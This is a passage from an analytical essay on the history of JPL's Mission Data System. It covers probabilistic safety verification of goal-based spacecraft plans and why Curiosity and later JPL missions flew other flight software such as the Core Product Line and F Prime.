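All these proofs assume that the software's estimate of the spacecraft's state is exact. Braman and Murray (2008) call this assumption unrealistic in *Safety Verification of Fault Tolerant Goal-based Control Programs with Estimation Uncertainty*. They calculate how likely a verified plan is to enter an unsafe state because an estimator is wrong.

The method tracks the actual and estimated values together. The software chooses a tactic based on the estimate, but whether that tactic is safe depends on the actual value. Suppose a rover may drive fast only when its sensor is good. If the sensor is poor but the estimator rates it as good, the rover will drive too fast, even though its plan has passed every check.

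Engineers need to know how often each state changes and how often its estimator is wrong. For a stage of the plan that lasts c time steps, where c is at least 2, the simplest version of the formula is:

P = a + W · (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(c−2)) · U

Here a is the probability of starting in an unsafe combination of actual and estimated values, and W lists the probabilities of starting in each acceptable combination. Q contains the probabilities of moving between acceptable combinations in one step, U contains the probabilities of moving from each acceptable combination to an unsafe one in one step, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the total probability that a run starts in or reaches an unsafe combination before the stage ends.

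Tracking both the actual and estimated values squares the number of combinations. The Titan plan had eight uncertain state variables with 768 combinations of values, so there were 589,824 pairs to track. Braman simplified the calculation by treating each time step as independent of the one before, and assumed that the estimators were right between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the state. After about 65 hours of computation, the probability of breaking the altitude rule came to 0.00915 ± 0.005 per time step.

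Braman described the failure probabilities as fairly low, which suggested a well-designed system. That is reasonable for a single step but not for a long mission, because the risk accumulates. The probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00915)ⁿ. It reaches about 9% after 10 steps, passes one half after 76 and reaches 90% after about 250. Across the stated margin of error, it passes one half between 49 and 167 steps. The craft would probably break the rule within about an hour and a quarter if each step lasted a minute, and within just over three days if each lasted an hour.

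A violation means flying too low in poor visibility with an uncertain position. The craft might still miss the terrain, so the figure is not the probability of a crash. Real estimation errors tend to persist, so violations would come in clusters and the first would usually come later than the formula predicts. Braman recommended treating the results as relative values, which are more useful for comparing two sensors or two versions of a plan than for predicting how long a craft will stay safe.

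### Beyond the plan

Checking goal networks is only part of verifying a mission. In 2004, Feather, Fesq and colleagues studied what verification would require for the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which was then due to use MDS, according to an abstract in JPL's bibliography. They found that the mission's success would depend on verifying the autonomy software, the MDS components and the complete system. Because traditional methods might not be adequate, they assessed both existing and emerging techniques.

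Braman's proofs cover a model of the plan, so they can't rule out a programming error in the scheduler or an estimator. *Mars Code*, an article on the Mars Science Laboratory's software, describes how engineers ran model checkers on mission-critical sections of the code itself to look for concurrency defects. These defects occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another.

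Delays inside the software also need a separate analysis. Gluch, Feiler and colleagues (2009) modeled MDS in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a notation for describing a system's components and how they interact. Their case study included an MDS program for controlling a heated camera. According to the abstract in JPL's bibliography, AADL could represent the main features of the architecture and was useful for analyzing latency, the time data take to pass through the system. Such analysis could show whether an estimate reaches a controller in time. The late re-elaboration in the 2007 experiment also involved planning, which can take much longer than passing data between components.

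Someone also has to decide which conditions are unsafe, because a model checker checks only for the conditions it is given. Owens, Herring and colleagues (2008) combined State Analysis with a hazard analysis based on MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. The State Analysis models describe how the system behaves, and the hazard analysis identifies dangers and the constraints needed to prevent them. Such constraints could supply the conditions for a model checker. They used the combination to specify an antenna-pointing mechanism for a hypothetical mission to an outer planet. The example shows that the methods can be combined, but it doesn't test whether the combination finds more hazards than older techniques.

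Even with a good list, Braman's method omits MDS's projections of future states, because including them would have restricted the plans further for little benefit. A plan that changes tactics when the battery is projected to go flat therefore has paths that the check doesn't cover.

The method also can't show that a plan will ever finish its task. A rover that stopped at the first sign of trouble and never moved again could satisfy every safety rule. For plans where continuous quantities are absent or unimportant, Braman suggested Spin, a model checker that can test whether a required event eventually happens. But Spin searches states individually, so large plans could overwhelm it even sooner than they would PHAVer.

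## Trials, missions and later JPL frameworks

JPL intended to fly MDS first on the Mars Smart Lander, an early version of the rover mission that became the Mars Science Laboratory (Bennett and Rasmussen, 2002, *Modeling relationships using graph state variables*). Engineers were to adapt one set of MDS frameworks for the cruise to Mars, the descent and landing, and the rover's work on the surface. The conference record dates the paper to 2002, while JPL's list gives March 2003.

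In March 2004, when Feather, Fesq and colleagues published their verification study, the Mars Science Laboratory still planned to adopt MDS as its software architecture and to use onboard autonomy for tasks such as path planning and obstacle avoidance, according to the abstract in JPL's bibliography. The researchers expected the mission to be the first science mission to rely on this combination. By then, MDS had run in ground tests, including some on rover hardware.

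### What Curiosity flew

The mission's rover, Curiosity, landed in August 2012 with software from a different line than MDS. Mikaelian, Manglapus and Tuszynski (2025), in *Evaluating Flight Software Effort Estimation and Reusability Approaches for Planetary Exploration*, trace that software back to Mars Pathfinder, which JPL landed in 1997. JPL usually copied an earlier mission's code and adapted it, a practice engineers call "clone and own". Oh (2023), in *Space Flight Software*, counts about 360,000 lines of handwritten C and 786,000 lines of generated C in Curiosity's software. The MDS frameworks are written in C++ and Java.

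Operators also kept the command sequence. NASA wrote in *Technologies of Broad Benefit*, a page on the mission's website in January 2009, that engineers would send the rover "a sequence of computer instructions" each day after testing it on surrogate rovers on Earth. The wording is loose because NASA wrote the page for the public, but it fits what is known of the code. JPL therefore probably dropped MDS from the mission between March 2004 and January 2009.

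The reason is unclear. Neither the 2009 page nor NASA Tech Briefs' 2014 description of the finished software mentions MDS. JPL's current overview of MDS, which has a 2026 clearance number, names no mission that has flown it. MDS has probably never controlled a spacecraft in flight, although this is inferred from that omission and not from a statement by JPL.

Some people involved in MDS seem to have worked on Curiosity. At least seven names in the NASA Tech Briefs credits also appear as authors in the MDS bibliography. They include Glenn Reeves, who co-wrote the 2000 paper on the architecture's themes, and Alex Moncada, who co-wrote the paper that JPL recommends as the complete description of MDS. So the team probably knew the architecture well, but matching names can't show that the rover used any of its design.

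One part of Curiosity's software, which controlled the landing, resembles MDS. According to NASA Tech Briefs, it triggered events both at prescribed times and when the vehicle reached particular states. Such a trigger only starts an action, so it isn't a goal in the MDS sense. To guard against defects in the landing software, the backup computer ran a simplified version called Second Chance in parallel with the main one, ready to take over within a fraction of a second.

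Curiosity also plans its own paths and detects hazards in stereo images, the two kinds of autonomy that Feather and colleagues gave as examples in 2004. In *Six Years and 184 Tickets*, Holloway, Denison and colleagues describe further additions in a software release that the mission approved in September 2022. One lets the rover process images while it drives instead of stopping first, which they expected to make each step of a drive about 50% faster. Another improves AEGIS, a program that picks targets for scientific observations without waiting for instructions from Earth. None of these features required operators to give up command sequences.

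### Trials on the ground

JPL continued to try out MDS and its ideas on the ground, and in 2008 Choi, Coleman and colleagues used them to control a prototype antenna array. NASA was considering a large array of dishes for the Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, and operators would have needed much more automation to run it. According to the abstract in JPL's bibliography, the team built the control system around state variables, goals and models of how the states interact. The control system could allocate resources and recover from faults within one part of the array or across the whole array.

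This was the strongest of the later trials because the team demonstrated the system on antenna hardware at JPL. But an antenna array is an easier setting than a spacecraft, since engineers can give it a faster computer and can go in person to a dish that has stopped working.

In a 2006 study, Morris, Ingham and colleagues applied State Analysis to a day of Mars Exploration Rover operations, including its engineering activities, science observations, flight rules and resource model. They specified a network of goals that would achieve the same objectives, with what they called several important additional benefits. The study suggests that goals can express a full working day, which is far more complicated than the short drive in the Rocky 7 experiment. But it was done only on paper, so it couldn't show whether the rover would have finished more work or whether operators would have needed less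 time to plan it.

The 2004 Golden Gate project tested real-time Java as a programming language. Java normally reclaims unused memory automatically, and the resulting pauses can make a control loop miss its deadline. Real-time Java lets time-critical code use memory outside the automatically managed area, but programmers must then follow stricter rules about how parts of the program share data. Dvorak and colleagues from JPL, Sun Microsystems and Carnegie Mellon examined how this affected programming. They also compared the speed of real-time Java on Linux with that of C++ on VxWorks, the operating system that Curiosity later used. These software benchmarks help assess whether Java could run a control system like MDS, but they didn't test whether goals work better than commands.

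In 2011, Braman and Wagner applied goal-based control to energy management on a crewed exploration vehicle, where astronauts have to plan each day around limited air and electricity. The problem suits MDS well because a battery limit has to hold all day, whatever the crew is doing. It is unclear from JPL's bibliography whether the software ran on a vehicle or in a simulation.

JPL and MIT also tried to combine MDS with Titan, an existing MIT program that uses models of a system to decide how to control it. Horvath, Ingham and colleagues (2006) reported both benefits and challenges in fitting Titan into the architecture. The strict division of roles in MDS may make a new component's job clearer, but a program that already represents states in its own way has to be adapted to the architecture.

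### The case for adoption and the case against

In a 2009 overview, Dvorak, Ingham and colleagues wrote that command sequences also handle unexpected scientific opportunities badly. Goals would reduce operators' workload by letting them concentrate on what the spacecraft should do while the software worked out how.

The abstract in JPL's bibliography also lists the areas that the move to goals would affect: operating processes and tools, the design of human interfaces, planning and scheduling, control architecture, fault protection, and verification. These areas offer good opportunities, but a mission would also have to change them. Curiosity's engineers could add one autonomous feature at a time and test it within a system they already understood, whereas a mission that adopted MDS in full would have had to change most of its engineering and operations at once.

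Dvorak also edited *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009), an agency-wide study that helps explain why such changes are hard to make. It found that pressure on cost and schedule led managers to cut almost everything except writing code. Projects often ignored good practices because nobody checked. Managers preferred software that had already flown, and they had no incentive to pay for improvements that would mainly help later missions.

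The study presents these as general problems at NASA, so they don't establish why the Mars Science Laboratory dropped MDS. The lack of incentive is particularly relevant, though, because the first mission to use MDS would have had to pay for new models, training and testing, while later missions would have received much of the benefit. The first mission's engineers would also have had to build the models with tools that few systems engineers used for real analysis, as Wagner and colleagues later acknowledged.

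New flight software is risky as well as expensive. According to Dvorak, even an exceptionally good development process leaves about one defect in every 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, Curiosity's 1.15 million lines would contain about 115 defects. Engineers have had more chances to find defects in code that has already flown, so a manager has good reason to prefer it.

But reusing code often saves less than managers expect. Mikaelian and colleagues describe most assumptions about inheritance at JPL as "wildly optimistic". For example, the team behind SMAP, a soil-moisture satellite, planned to inherit 83% of its flight software but inherited only 32%. Once a module needs changes to more than 50–60% of its code, JPL treats it as new. Inherited designs can also add complexity. In an article from NASA (2013), a member of the Mars Science Laboratory team said the mission had not handled complexity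 well when it followed the Mars Exploration Rovers in using the rover's electronics to control the entire flight from launch to landing.

Limited computing power and memory were another obstacle. Curiosity's RAD750, a processor built for space, is much slower than the workstation on which Barrett and colleagues timed their planner. Holloway and colleagues report that the rover's remaining memory could not hold a full replacement for its mobility component. JPL later reworked the C++ version of MDS to run more efficiently. The obstacle is smaller on some newer vehicles. The Ingenuity helicopter, which landed on Mars in 2021, had a four-core 2.2 GHz processor and 2 GB of memory, according to Oh.

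Engineers can't easily postpone the choice of architecture until after launch. Curiosity's 2022 software release kept the existing architecture, yet 27 developers took three and a half years to write it, and testing took more than two years after that. Replacing command sequences would be a much larger job, and by the time staff have experienced their limits, the mission is already operating.

*Lisping at JPL* (Garret, 2002) describes how JPL treated another unfamiliar technology, Lisp, the programming language of Remote Agent. Ron Garret worked on MDS and published under the name Erann Gat. When the Deep Space 1 project ran late and over budget, an engineer told a review meeting that getting rid of Lisp would be the best single improvement. JPL then reduced Remote Agent from the spacecraft's main software to a two-day experiment. Garret later tried to bring Lisp into MDS and hired a programmer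 to produce a version of Lisp one-eighth the size of the one that had flown, but after two years nobody was going to use it.

Garret calls the account "highly biased", and it concerns a language that MDS did not depend on. It doesn't explain the decision about Curiosity. Scaling back Remote Agent is still a useful precedent, because the software later worked in space. A project in trouble has to cut something, and the least familiar part is an easy choice even when it didn't cause the trouble.

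### State Analysis and fault protection after MDS

State Analysis was easier to adopt than the flight software because a project could use it during early design and still fly conventional code. In 2007, Kordon described two pilot projects at JPL that combined state analyses with performance simulations and mission planning. According to the abstract in JPL's bibliography, engineers tried this approach in the early planning of two deep-space missions. In 2012, Wagner and colleagues published an ontology that mapped the terms of State Analysis to SysML, a standard diagram language for systems engineering, so engineers could express State Analysis models in general-purpose tools instead of relying on JPL's own databases.

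The designers' ideas about fault protection also reached a wider audience. In a 2008 paper, Rasmussen made the case for uniting fault protection with ordinary control in guidance, navigation and control. He argued that most spacecraft software obscured the connection between fault protection and ordinary control, which led to unnecessary complexity, brittle designs and gaps in coverage. A year later, Dvorak's NASA study similarly found that separating fault management from ordinary control was at odds with control theory, and it recommended that NASA correct this.

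The study's instructions also named MDS as an example of an architecture that lets engineers decide which functions belong on the spacecraft and which on the ground. NASA was therefore still treating MDS as a useful model for reducing complexity around the time JPL was building the Mars Science Laboratory without it.

### The software that JPL still offers

JPL continued to develop the MDS frameworks after choosing a different approach for Curiosity's software. NASA Tech Briefs' *Mission Data System Java Edition Version 7* (2013) credits the release to William Reinholtz and David Wagner. Reinholtz is also named on the Golden Gate paper, so he probably worked on both projects.

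JPL's *Software*, which also has a 2026 clearance number, describes the current C++ version as a second-generation design. It includes the goal scheduler, the components that elaborate and execute goals, and tools for measuring memory use and speed. The Java version has similar capabilities, and programmers can translate an application from one to the other fairly easily. Caltech, which manages JPL for NASA, offers the frameworks and example code for license and has made the other MDS and State Analysis materials publicly available.

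### Flight software after Curiosity

JPL eventually built a common base for the flight software of several missions, which had been one of the aims of MDS. Work on what became the Flight Software Core Product Line began in 2013. According to Mikaelian and colleagues, JPL wanted to give each new mission a reusable core instead of repeatedly cloning and adapting code. They trace the core's design and code back through Curiosity and SMAP to Pathfinder, and the lineage they document doesn't include MDS.

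The core also groups components into partitions rather than separating estimation from control. Each partition has its own region of memory and a fixed share of the processor's time, so if one fails, it can't corrupt another's memory or take its processing time. This protects the spacecraft from many software defects, but it adds no representation of what a command is meant to achieve.

By 2025, the core was running on the main computers of two spacecraft, Psyche, which is going to a metallic asteroid, and Europa Clipper, which will study one of Jupiter's moons. Psyche was the first mission to operate with it. Both missions had planned to adapt the same core, but they ended up with different versions, partly because nobody had designed the inherited code for reuse.

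Europa Clipper keeps sequencing and separate fault protection, the two features that MDS was most clearly meant to replace. Mikaelian and colleagues list sequencing among its software's functions, along with a fault-management system made up of monitors and responses. The monitors follow a pattern partly inherited from Curiosity, in which a local monitor triggers a local response and a system monitor triggers a system-wide one. The engineers added an explicit precondition that the software checks when it evaluates each monitor. This makes the responses more selective, but fault protection is still separate from the logic that carries out the plan.

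F Prime, another JPL framework, at first looks more like MDS because both rely on components with explicit interfaces and on models that correspond closely to code. NASA's *F Prime* (2022) describes a C++ framework in which developers build software from components that communicate through well-defined interfaces called ports. They can model the components and their connections, then generate part of the code automatically.

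F Prime resembles MDS mostly in how programmers organize the software. MDS prescribes what its main components do, whereas an F Prime component can do whatever the developer chooses. A team could use F Prime to build estimators and controllers or, just as easily, to run a list of timed commands. The Ingenuity team did the latter, sending the helicopter new sequences from Earth in the morning before its flights.

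The two projects may have had a contributor in common. Oh credits the slides on Ingenuity's software to Canham, and a T. Canham co-wrote the Golden Gate paper. This is much weaker evidence of influence than the documented inheritance from Pathfinder to Europa Clipper. F Prime had already flown on several small missions before Ingenuity, including the ASTERIA satellite, and the helicopter team chose it partly to build on that work. In 2025, Mikaelian and colleagues listed F Prime and the Core Product Line among the frameworks JPL was promoting to increase reuse.
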